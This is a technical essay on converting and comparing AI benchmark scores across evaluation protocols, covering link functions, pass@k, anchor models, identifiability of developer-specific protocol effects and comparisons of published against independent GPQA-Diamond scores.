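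*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) divides such shifts into two parts. It studies language models that judge pairs of answers, choosing one from each pair, under an original set-up and several altered ones. Its equation gives each judge a slope and an intercept, then adds a shift common to all judges for each altered condition and a deviation for each combination of judge and condition. The equivalent for benchmark scores is κ_bp = κ_b + δ_p + u_bp, where δ_p is the shift that protocol p applies to all benchmarks and u_bp is its extra effect on benchmark b. If four protocols each cover the same ten benchmarks, shared shifts add only three unknowns to the ten benchmark intercepts, because one protocol serves as the baseline. A separate intercept for every combination adds 30.

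If the slope can also vary, a protocol can widen or narrow the gaps between models. Suppose protocol A has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and protocol B has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 1.5. A model with a capability of 0 scores 50% under A and 37.8% under B. One with a capability of 2 scores 88.1% under A and 92.4% under B. The lines cross at a capability of 1, where both protocols give 73.1%. A complicated scaffold could have this effect if weak models make mistakes using it and strong ones use it well.

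If every combination of benchmark and protocol has its own intercept, slope and noise level, the equation doesn't account for two combinations using the same questions. It treats GPQA-Diamond under protocol A and GPQA-Diamond under protocol B as separate tests, as different as GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench. Only models with scores under both protocols connect the two.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, apply this approach to changes in testing methods over time. They study how quickly a model loses its share of revenue after release, so they need to compare the capabilities of models released over more than two years. Their benchmark results come from Artificial Analysis, which also publishes a composite index. The index has had three named versions since 2024 and was rescaled at least five more times without a name change. When Zhang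 and colleagues compared the same models' index scores before and after a rescaling, the median ratio ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, so the index can't be used as a single series without correcting for these changes.

They went back to the separate benchmarks and looked for changes of method in archived copies of the results. They counted a benchmark as a new test when, between consecutive copies, more than half of the models scored in both had a different score and the median change was at least one percentage point. After dropping tests with fewer than 15 models, they had 40 tests from 33 benchmark columns. They limited accuracies to between 0.5% and 99.5%, converted them to logits, standardised each test, and fitted each with a line that had its own intercept, positive slope and noise level.

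Models that stayed available through several changes make it possible to put scores from different tests on one scale. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has scores on 17 of the tests, spanning 2024 to 2026. The comparison works only if a model stays the same between tests, so when a name comes to refer to an updated network, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a new model. The fit is good, with a median correlation of 0.88 between actual and fitted scores across tests and no test below 0.70.

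As a check, they also linked the versions of the composite index by giving each archived copy a single shift on a logarithmic scale, with no separate slopes. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

The rule for spotting new versions misses some changes of method. If a change shifts the scores of 40% of the models by 5 points, the rule still treats the benchmark as a single test. It also misses a new protocol that the evaluator applies only to new models, because no existing score changes. Developers usually change their protocols this way, as Anthropic did on SWE-bench.

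Scores collected from developers are also harder to split into separate tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, gathered 5,371 of them, for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and fitted one rising curve per benchmark. In 38 benchmarks they found differences in evaluation settings that they could not resolve. When they left those benchmarks out of the fit, their predictions of how models would rank on 66 others improved, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.794 to 0.815. Some of the gain may come from the change in the mix of benchmarks, but it suggests that mixing protocols made the predictions somewhat worse. Splitting the 38 benchmarks by protocol would have kept their information but created many tests with few scores, because only 10.3% of the possible scores exist even before any split.

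### Converting a score from one protocol to another

Suppose models X and Y have scores under both protocols, and model Z has only a score under B.

| Model | Score under A | Score under B | Logit under A | Logit under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50.0% | 62.2% | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 73.1% | 81.8% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Z | ? | 88.1% | ? | 2.0 |

X and Y are *anchor models*, models tested under two or more protocols. The origin and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary, so we can set X's capability to 0 and Y's to 1. Protocol A then has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Under protocol B, X has a logit of 0.5 and Y has a logit of 1.5, so the intercept is 0.5 and the slope is 1. Both models' logits are therefore 0.5 higher under B than under A.

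Z's logit of 2.0 under B is equal to 0.5 plus its capability, so its capability is 1.5. Under A its expected logit is also 1.5, which is a score of 81.8%. In general, if the two lines have different slopes, the conversion is

g(y_A) = κ_A + (λ_A/λ_B)·(g(y_B) − κ_B)

The capability θ has dropped out. It was needed to justify a straight conversion, but the conversion itself uses only the two lines.

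An analyst could also draw the line through the raw percentages. Between X and Y, the score rises by 23.1 points under A and 19.5 under B, which gives a slope of 1.184 when calculated from the unrounded scores. Z scores 6.3 points above Y under B, so its predicted score under A is 7.5 points above Y's, at 80.6%. The two answers differ by 1.2 points, too little to detect on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

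The choice of scale matters more for models farther from the anchor models. If Z had scored 98% under B, the logit line would predict 96.7% under A and the raw line 92.3%, which are failure rates of 3.3% and 7.7%. The raw line also predicts only 94.7% under A for a model with a perfect score under B, and negative scores for models below 20% under B. Both lines fit X and Y perfectly, so those two models' scores don't help in choosing between the lines, but a third anchor model near the top of the range would help.

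A variable slope also makes the conversion more sensitive to noise. On a benchmark with 198 questions, Y's score under B has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If chance had raised that score by 2.7 points, to 84.5%, Z's converted score would fall from 81.8% to 77.8% with a separate slope for B. With the slope fixed at 1 and the shift averaged over the two anchor models, it would fall only to 80.3%. Fixing the slope is better when the protocols have equal slopes, but if their slopes differ, the converted score is precise but wrong.

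### A line on one scale is a curve on another

Sometimes the scale follows from what the protocol does. Let p be the chance that a model solves one particular task in a single attempt. If its attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With five attempts, a 20% chance of success becomes 67.2%, and a 60% chance becomes 99.0%. On the logit scale, these rises are about 2.1 and 4.2, and the rise from a 90% chance is 9.3. The protocol effect on this scale therefore depends heavily on the model, even though every model gets the same four extra attempts. A straight line with a different slope doesn't fit either, because the slope of the five-attempt logit against the one-attempt logit grows from 1 on nearly hopeless tasks towards 5 on nearly certain ones.

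On another scale the effect is constant. Take the logarithm of the chance of failure, which is k times as large after k attempts as after one:

log(1 − pass@k) = k·log(1 − p)

Change the sign on both sides and take the logarithm again:

log(−log(1 − pass@k)) = log k + log(−log(1 − p))

On the *complementary log-log* scale, log(−log(1 − p)), moving from one attempt to k adds exactly log k, whatever the value of p. For five attempts that is 1.61. *Generalised Linear Models for Dependent Binary Outcomes* (2019) derives the scale for infections. A person who faces a constant risk Λ over a period escapes infection with probability e^(−Λ), so the chance of infection becomes log Λ on this scale. Five attempts at a task are like five periods of exposure. The scale treats success and failure differently, as *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) points out, whereas swapping them on the logit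 scale only changes the sign. This asymmetry suits repeated attempts, where one success is enough but overall failure requires every attempt to fail.

The result depends on the attempts being independent. A model that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from five tries. It also holds for one task, or for tasks of equal difficulty, and benchmark scores are averages over tasks that differ a lot. The four benchmarks in this table all give a model 50% on the first attempt:

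| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | Shift on the log-log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 50% | 96.9% | 1.61 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 83.3% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 on half the tasks, 0.1 on the rest | 50% | 70.5% | 0.57 |
| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50.0% | 0 |

When difficulty varies, many of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model would have solved anyway or can hardly solve at all. The average of (1 − p)^k over the tasks is then larger than the kth power of the average of 1 − p, so extra attempts can add at most the log k shift. Two models with the same pass@1 can also have different pass@5 scores because they differ in which tasks are hard for them, so no link based on the average score alone can convert exactly between pass@1 and pass@5 on any scale.

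With many attempts per task, the hardest tasks determine the result. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that if the density of tasks with a very small p, the chance of success on one attempt, is proportional to p^(α−1), the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−α). If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then α = 1 and exactly 1/(k + 1) of the tasks remain unsolved, or about 1% after 100 attempts. If every task had p = 0.5, practically none would remain after 20. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the converse, that the unsolved share follows this power law only if the density of tasks near p = 0 has this form.

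An evaluator with results for each task can avoid the problem by converting task by task and then averaging, but putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an unbiased estimator, which is the share of all groups of k attempts, drawn from N recorded attempts, that include at least one success. With s successes, that share is 1 − C(N−s, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass@5 of 77.8%, while the simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 67.2%. A task with no successes gets an estimate of zero for every k, although the model might have solved it with more attempts.

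For most protocol differences, such as a new scaffold or a longer prompt, there is no derivation of this kind, and the data rarely show which link shape is right. Ho and colleagues refitted their scores with a straight line on the raw percentage scale, cut off at 0% and 100%. The line had an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. Most of their scores evidently lie where the two shapes are close together. But conversions near the ceiling, where the leading models are, depend on the part of the curve that the data constrain least.

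An accurate ranking of models doesn't guarantee accurate score conversions, because conversions depend on the distances between models. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998). But the distances changed enough to lower the estimated annual decline in log quality-adjusted prices from 0.89 to 0.38, taking the capability estimates at face value. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate dropped from 0.51 to 0.34.

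There is a way to test for constant shifts without choosing a scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains the underlying theory, which psychologists developed for abilities that nobody can lay end to end like rods. It relies only on which scores are higher than which. Take three models and three protocols, with these invented scores:

| Model | Basic protocol | Better protocol | Best protocol |
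|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Middling | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Strong | 55% | 65% | 80% |

No increasing transformation of these scores, logit or otherwise, can turn the protocols into constant shifts. If one could, switching from the basic to the better protocol would add more on the transformed scale than switching from the weak to the middling model, because the weak model with the better protocol outscores the middling model with the basic one (40% to 35%). Switching from the better to the best protocol would also add more than switching from the middling to the strong model, because the middling model with the best protocol outscores the strong model with the better one (70% to 65%). Together, these imply that the weak model with the best protocol outscores the strong model with the basic one, but it actually scores lower (50% to 55%).

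Psychologists can seldom run this test on people, who answer each question once, but evaluators can have a language model answer the same question hundreds of times and estimate its chance of success directly. They would need these repeated answers because a 5-point gap between two runs on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Lines that can bend

A *relaxed-linear link* is a straight line by default that allows limited departures, with a penalty on each one. It can be written as

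g(y) = κ_bp + λ_bp·θ_m + h_bp(θ_m) + error

where h_bp is the departure from the line. No published work on AI evaluation appears to use the term "relaxed linear" for such a link, but the ingredients are well established in statistics, and some of them have reached AI research under other names.

The mildest departure is a floor or a ceiling. Guessing gives about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that knows nothing does not score 0%. A link with floor c and ceiling d is

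y = c + (d − c)·σ(κ_bp + λ_bp·θ_m)

where σ is the S-curve that undoes the logit. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 40% is one fifth of the way up, so its logit is −1.39 instead of −0.41. A score of 30% has a logit of −2.64 instead of −0.85. Ignoring the floor makes the gap between these two models look about a third of its proper size.

Ceilings are harder to set because they depend on errors in the benchmark that nobody has fully counted. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in 82 SWE-bench Verified tasks. If all 82 were unsolvable, the ceiling would be 83.6%, well below the score reported for Claude Fable 5. A protocol can also have its own ceiling, for instance if it stops a fixed share of runs for lack of memory, however capable the model is.

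Near a score ceiling, the link is almost flat, so capability cannot be inferred from the score. A tiny difference in score could correspond to a large difference in capability or to none. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from this problem. Its baseline estimate uses only saturated scores and gives every new model the average capability of the reference models. A more flexible link would not help, because saturated scores no longer contain the information needed to distinguish the models' capabilities.

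A *spline* allows bends elsewhere. It consists of several simple pieces, often straight, that join at points called knots. Suppose a third anchor model, W, scores 88.1% under A and 96% under B. Its logit under A is 2, so its capability is 2. The old line for B predicted a logit of 2.5, or 92.4%, but W's actual logit is 3.18.

There are now two ways to convert Z's score of 88.1% to a score under A. The best-fitting line through the three anchor models, taking their capabilities from A, has an intercept of 0.39 and a slope of 1.34. It gives Z 76.9%. A spline with a knot at Y has a slope of 1 below Y and 1.68 above it. It passes through all three models exactly and gives Z 78.5%.

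A penalty produces a compromise between them. Let δ be the change of slope at the knot, and choose the line and δ to minimise

(sum of squared errors) + ρ·δ²

For these three models, δ = 0.68/(1 + 6ρ). The link bends by the full 0.68 with no penalty and approaches a straight line as the penalty grows. At ρ = 1/6 it bends half as much, and Z gets 77.8%. A smooth curve works the same way, with a penalty on its total curvature.

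The right penalty depends on how precise the scores are. The single line misses X by 2.7 points and Y by 3.1. With 198 questions, the standard errors are 3.4 points for X and 2.7 for Y, so chance could easily produce misses of this size, and they are little evidence for the bend. With 14,000 questions, as in MMLU, the same misses would be far larger than chance would be expected to produce.

A link of this kind should never slope downwards. If it did, one score could correspond to two capabilities, and a better model could have a lower expected score. The whole scale could also be reversed. *Microstate Response Model* (2026), a proposal in test theory, allows some questions to have curves that fall in places, for example where a half-understood idea misleads better students. It warns that such models tend to rate the weak as strong unless they are given an additional restriction. Its restriction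 applies to the test as a whole, and for a test with a single question it requires that question's curve to rise or stay level everywhere. A reported benchmark score is like a single-question test because it enters the equation as one number.

*Isotonic regression* drops the straight line and requires only that scores never fall as capability rises. It finds the sequence closest to the data that meets this requirement. If four models in order of capability score 40%, 55%, 50% and 70%, it replaces the middle two scores with their average, 52.5%. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses the method to find faulty questions, such as those with a wrong answer key, because scores on two questions that test the same ability should rise together, though not necessarily in a straight line. The method is adequate for finding faults but much weaker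 for converting scores, because it gives no information about scores between or beyond those of the observed models.

### What a penalty assumes

The best-developed theory of small, penalised departures comes from survey research. Researchers who compare values or abilities across countries need *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same underlying attitude have the same expected answers wherever they live. The strict version requires every question to have exactly the same intercept and slope in every country, and real questionnaires seldom meet this requirement. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that several researchers have complained that the strict criteria needlessly discourage comparison. The statisticians Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov therefore proposed an approximate version.

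Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013), in *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, describe approximate invariance as replacing exact zeros with approximate ones. The analyst gives the difference between two countries' intercepts a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance, rather than fixing the difference at zero. *An application of Bayesian measurement invariance to modelling cognition over time* calls the parameters "tethered", meaning that they can differ only by an amount too small to matter. Exact invariance is the special case where the variance is zero.

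For AI scores, the protocol's departure from the benchmark's usual intercept would be u_bp, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance τ². This prior is the same as adding a penalty of u_bp²/τ² to the fit. Slopes can have their own penalty.

The choice of τ² assumes how large protocol effects usually are. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of a European survey, tried variances of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, then freed the parameters that still differed considerably. Survey items have different units, but if τ² were 0.01 on the logit scale, 95% of protocol effects would be within 0.2 logits, or about 5 percentage points for a model at 50%. With a variance of 0.5, they would be within about 30 points. The largest scaffold effect on GPT-5's SWE-bench score is 11 points, or 0.49 logits from a starting score of 60%. That is nearly five standard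 deviations when τ² is 0.01, so a variance that suits survey translations would make an effect of this size almost impossible under the prior.

The consequences are easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose n models have a score under a new protocol, other tests have already fixed their capabilities, and on average they score d logits above the benchmark's usual line. The estimated protocol effect is

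û = d·nτ²/(nτ² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors. Take a real effect of 0.5 logits and Zhu's error of 0.449. With τ² = 0.01 and two models, the estimate is only 0.05. With 20 models it is 0.25, still half the real effect. With τ² = 0.25, two models are enough to give 0.36.

Analysts can check whether a prior is too tight by lowering its variance step by step and tracking the posterior predictive p-value, a measure of fit. Values near 0.5 indicate a good fit, and the value drops when the prior rules out real differences. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Overexcitability Questionnaire-Two* uses this check in comparing men's and women's answers to a personality questionnaire. For one part of the questionnaire, the value was 0.540 with a variance of 0.01 and 0.559 with a variance of one billionth, which allows differences of only about 0.00006, so the two groups' parameters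 were practically equal. A similar check on a table of AI scores would show whether small protocol effects fit the data, but only where the same models, or models of known capability, appear under several protocols.

A squared penalty also assumes that departures are many and small. One effect of 0.5 adds 0.25/τ² to the penalty, while five effects of 0.1 add 0.05/τ² in total. If one unusual scaffold caused the whole difference, the fit tends to spread that difference over other terms. Freeing the parameters that differ most, as in the European survey study, reduces this problem.

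The most serious assumption concerns capability, which usually has a very weak penalty or, as in Epoch AI's index, none within a wide range. Suppose a developer's models score 0.5 logits higher than expected on each of eight benchmarks, always under the developer's own protocol. With τ² = 0.01, explaining this by eight protocol effects adds 25 to the penalty for each benchmark, or 200 in all. Explaining it by higher capability adds nothing. The fit will therefore attribute the whole difference to capability, even if the scaffold produced it. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, so the penalty determines the attribution. Whether data can separate κ and λ from capability at all depends on who tested which models.

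### The price of flexibility

Each extra parameter needs anchor models. The minimum numbers below apply when the anchor models' capabilities are already known and the fit has no penalty.

| Link for a new protocol | Unknowns | Fewest anchor models |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 1 | 1 |
| Shift and slope | 2 | 2, of different capability |
| Shift, slope and one bend at a fixed point | 3 | 3, spread across the range |
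| Shift, slope, floor and ceiling | 4 | 4, some close to each limit |
| Shift, slope and seven bends | 9 | 9, spread across the range |

With the minimum number of anchor models, the link fits them perfectly, leaving no data to check whether it is right. In practice an analyst needs several times that many, but anchor models are scarce because models are rarely measured twice on the same benchmark.

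Even a separate noise level for each benchmark can be too much to estimate from sparse data. When Zhu tried this, the estimated noise collapsed toward zero on benchmarks with few scores, because a flexible fit can pass almost exactly through a handful of points. Such a benchmark then looks nearly free of error and gets far too much weight, so Zhu went back to one noise level for all 64 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues could estimate separate levels because they required at least 15 models per test, had a median of 17 tests per model, and used priors to keep the estimates reasonable.

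With unlimited flexibility in the links, the equation can fit any scores. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) makes this point about a closely related problem: if the links are expressive enough, a single number can encode any behaviour. For example, if a model is assigned the "capability" 0.500622, and the link for protocol A uses the first three decimal digits while the link for protocol B uses the next three, the equation returns exactly 50.0% and 62.2%. Any other pair of scores could be encoded in the same way. The fit is perfect whether or not the models have a common capability, so it is no evidence that they do.

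Requiring links to rise rules out this trick but still constrains the scores very little. If each protocol can have its own rising curve of any shape, the equation predicts only that all protocols rank the models in the same order. In the example with X, Y and Z, a rising link allows any score for Z under A from 73.1% to 100%. The estimate of 81.8% came from assuming that the link is a straight line on the logit scale.

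Testing on data left out of the fit can show whether the extra bends are worth having. Smolin and Wilder asked language models about 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on one hidden number per case, the model's degree of belief, and that each yes-or-no answer had a linear link to it on the logit scale. They then estimated the belief from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly.

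Replacing the lines with splines or adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. This does not prove that straight links suit benchmark scores, because prompts are only one part of a protocol and a belief about a patient is not a capability. It is still the closest published comparison between straight and flexible links for language models. Similarly, in Lin and Lin's results on developers' scores, a straight-line factor ranked held-out results at least as well as their curves did.

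## Separating a developer's protocol from the quality of its models

Giving each protocol its own link corrects for protocol differences only if the scores contain information about those differences, and the scores developers report for their own models often do not. Suppose developers A and B both report results on two benchmarks, and each tests only its own models under its own protocol. The table gives two solutions for developer B, with invented numbers.

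| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of model B1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Capability of model B2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Intercept on benchmark 1 (slope 1.0) | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Intercept on benchmark 2 (slope 1.5) | −1.0 | −0.25 |
| Predicted scores of B1 | 73.1% and 62.2% | 73.1% and 62.2% |
| Predicted scores of B2 | 88.1% and 88.1% | 88.1% and 88.1% |

Both solutions predict exactly the same scores, but in the first B has better models, and in the second it has a more generous protocol. If A's best model has a capability of 1.75, it ranks below B2 in the first solution and above it in the second.

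### Why more scores of the same kind do not help

The example works for any developer d that tests only its own models, and for any number k. Add k to the capability of each of its models, and subtract λ_bd·k from its intercept on each benchmark b, where λ_bd is the slope of its link. The predicted score on the logit scale is then

(κ_bd − λ_bd·k) + λ_bd·(θ_m + k) = κ_bd + λ_bd·θ_m

The terms with k cancel, so every predicted score stays the same. The two solutions in the table differ by k = −0.5.

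Every value of k predicts the same scores, so the quality of the fit cannot show which value is right. In statistical terms, the data do not *identify* the developer's intercepts. Even unlimited test questions would only measure each score more precisely. Adding another model from the same developer or another benchmark does not help either, because the new model's capability shifts along with the others and the new benchmark's intercept can offset the shift.

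Letting slopes differ between developers adds another ambiguity, because doubling all of a developer's capabilities and halving its slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Each developer then has its own arbitrary origin and unit. With ten developers, that makes 20 arbitrary constants, and choosing an origin and a unit for the whole scale fixes only two of them.

Shifting the capability estimates of all of one developer's models by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. B2 is 1 unit more capable than B1 in both solutions, so B's scores can be used to track its own progress as long as its protocol stays the same. Anthropic has changed its SWE-bench protocol frequently, which makes even its own models hard to compare on that benchmark.

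Assuming that a protocol adds the same number of logits on every benchmark would let us separate its effect from model capability without new data, because higher capability adds more logits on benchmarks with steeper slopes. On Epoch AI's index, WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21, so a model that is 3 points more capable gains 0.24 logits on the first and 0.63 on the second. If a developer's models did 0.4 logits better than expected on both, its protocol would seem to be raising their scores. But real protocols help more on some benchmarks than others. Looser memory limits, for instance, raised scores far more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench. Under the assumption, such differences between benchmarks would be mistaken for differences in capability.

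### Answers that come from the prior

Statistical software usually returns a single estimate anyway, because the analyst has given it a prior or a rule that singles out one value of k. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tested how good such estimates are. They created 20 synthetic agents with known levels of eight capabilities, simulated their answers to about 19,500 benchmark questions, and tried to recover the capabilities from those answers. Their equation subtracts the demands of each question from the agent's capabilities and adds an intercept. Raising all of an agent's capabilities and lowering its intercept by the same amount leaves the result unchanged, just as with a developer's protocol.

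| Intercept | Recovery of overall level (r) | Recovery of profile shape (r) | Correct comparisons of suitability for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | 0.12 | 0.92 | 53% |
| One shared by all agents | 0.98 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Set to its true value | 0.98 | 0.92 | 89% |

With a separate intercept for each agent, the estimates still captured what each agent was relatively good and bad at, because different questions require different capabilities. But each agent's estimated overall level was almost unrelated to its true level. When the group used the estimates to judge which of two agents was better suited to a work activity, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

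The priors explain why. Each capability had a prior standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of eight capabilities had one of 0.28, while the intercept had one of 5. When the data cannot separate average capability from the intercept, the priors alone determine how the fit divides a difference in level, and each gets a share proportional to its prior variance. Capability gets 0.28²/(0.28² + 5²), or 0.3% of the difference, and the intercept gets the rest. An index with a flat prior on capability and a narrow one on protocol effects errs in the opposite direction by attributing too much of the difference to capability.

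The shared intercept's success is also of limited reassurance, because the simulation gave all 20 agents the same intercept. If developers' protocols differ, a model with a shared intercept will treat those differences as differences in capability, and the error won't be visible in the fit.

Requiring protocol effects to sum to zero has the same weakness. If ten developers have no models in common, applying the rule across developers removes one of the ten arbitrary constants and leaves nine. Requiring each developer's effects to average zero over its benchmarks removes all ten, but only by assuming that no developer's protocol is more generous overall than another's, which is the point in dispute.

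### What an anchor model adds

One extra test can show which solution is correct. Suppose developer A runs B1 on benchmark 1 under A's own protocol, where the link has an intercept of 0.2 and a slope of 1, and B1 scores 66.8%. The logit of that score is 0.7, so B1's capability is 0.5 and the second solution is correct. Adding k to the capabilities of B's models would now change the prediction for this new score. Lowering A's intercept could cancel the change, but then the capabilities of all of A's models would also have to rise by k. The only remaining possible shift is to move every model by the same amount, which just changes the origin of the scale.

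This one score also determines B's intercept on benchmark 2, because it places B1 and B2 on the same scale as A's models. One score is enough only if a single capability number is valid for both benchmarks. Claude models are relatively stronger at software than at mathematics, so an anchor score from a programming benchmark would place them too high for mathematics.

If the two developers' slopes can also differ, one anchor model is not enough to determine B's unit. With B2 as a second anchor, A can compare the gap between the two models on both scales. If the units match, B2 should score 84.6% under A's protocol (a logit of 1.7). If B2 scores 90.0% instead (a logit of 2.2), the gap between B1 and B2 is 1.5 units on A's scale, not 1. Two anchors of equal capability would not help because there would be no gap to compare.

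Copying a rival's published score into a results table does not create an anchor, because the rival's protocol produced that score. Someone has to run the rival's model again, and Türkoğlu found that few makers of open-weight models do this. The repository maintained by Batzner and colleagues could help, since it records whether the developer or an outside party ran each test and keeps conflicting scores as separate entries. But it seldom has both kinds of result for the same model and benchmark, and the developers' entries don't include the settings needed to identify the protocol.

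With many developers, the anchors also have to connect all of them. The scores can be drawn as a network with a point for each model, a point for each combination of benchmark and protocol, and a line for each score. If the network falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own arbitrary origin. Economists who estimate two sets of effects at once have a formal test for such separation. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) explains that the number of pieces equals the number of zero eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes its connections. Least squares has a unique solution only if there is one piece and the analyst fixes the origin.

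A connected network can still be fragile. If a single anchor links developers A and B, every comparison between their models includes that anchor's error. If C is connected to A only through B, comparing A and C adds the error of the link between B and C. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) measures this fragility by the network's smallest positive eigenvalue, which is small when few links hold the network together. In the paper's application to teachers' effects on pupils, the network was too poorly connected for the usual statistical methods to be reliable.

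Model and scaffold effects are also hard to separate on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs with 111 models and 65 scaffolds, and 93 of the models appeared in only one scaffold. Bulut then repeatedly removed models with one scaffold and scaffolds with one model until every remaining model and scaffold had at least two partners. This left a core of 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Bulut points out that outside this core, the prior mostly determines how credit is divided between model and scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a similar core of 7 models and 10 scaffolds.

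### How many anchor models are enough

Even a well-placed anchor gives only a rough estimate of the difference between two protocols, partly because of sampling error. At a score of 60% on n questions, the standard error on the logit scale is 1/√(n × 0.6 × 0.4), which is 0.091 for 500 questions. If two runs were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √2 times as large, or 0.13. The actual standard error is somewhat smaller because both runs use the same questions.

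The larger part comes from model–protocol interaction, meaning that a scaffold can suit one model better than another. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, Bulut's estimate for SWE-bench Verified. Each anchor has one such effect under each protocol, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.54 × √2, or 0.76. Together, the two sources of error give a standard error of √(0.76² + 0.13²), or 0.77, for one anchor. With N independent anchors, it falls to 0.77/√N.

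| Anchor models | Questions for each | Standard error (logits) | Range of one standard error around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.77 | 41% to 76% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 41% to 76% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.24 | 54% to 66% |
| 37 | 500 | 0.13 | 57% to 63% |

Asking ten models 500 questions each cuts the error by more than two thirds, while asking one model 5,000 questions takes as many answers but barely reduces it. Similarly, in Bulut's simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, running more of the possible model-scaffold pairs improved the estimates, while going from 200 to 500 tasks made little difference.

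Thirty-seven anchors are enough for a 95% interval of ±0.25 logits, or about 6 percentage points either way at a score of 60%. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 150 anchors. If the interactions were half as large, ten anchors would give the same ±0.25. Even if the average difference between the two protocols were measured perfectly, the difference for any one model could still be 0.76 logits away from that average.

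These figures also assume that the anchors' deviations are independent, which is doubtful when all the anchors come from one developer. For example, OpenAI may train its models to work in Codex CLI, and all of them would then do unusually well there. If a developer's models shared half of the interaction variance, ten anchors from that developer would leave a standard error of 0.57 instead of 0.24. Third-party models are especially useful as anchors because neither protocol was built around them.

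Submissions that name the same model and scaffold may not share a protocol either. *Coding Agents Have Converged* lists five combinations of model and scaffold that teams had submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard more than once. The median range within a combination was 27 tasks, or 5.4 percentage points, whereas sampling error alone would typically separate two submissions by about 2 points. At the extreme, three submissions of the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. An analyst's conclusion would depend heavily on which of these runs was used as an anchor.

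### Developers' scores against independent runs

Developers' offsets on GPQA-Diamond can be estimated directly. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested and compared its own score for that model with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | Gap (logits) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
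| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | +0.09 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | +0.09 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | −0.01 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | +0.13 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | +0.04 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | +0.13 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | +0.02 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | −0.11 | 2.7 |

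The average gap is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 if the errors are independent, and no single gap is larger than Epoch AI's standard error. Mistral published no GPQA score, and Epoch AI used a result from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed, so Mistral's gap does not measure a developer's offset. The other seven gaps give no sign that developers inflate their scores on this benchmark by much.

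With one model per developer, though, the comparison could miss a moderate offset, because a gap would have to reach 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. The estimates are also of little use for harder cases, because GPQA-Diamond needs no scaffold, and the scaffold is the part of a protocol that can change scores the most.

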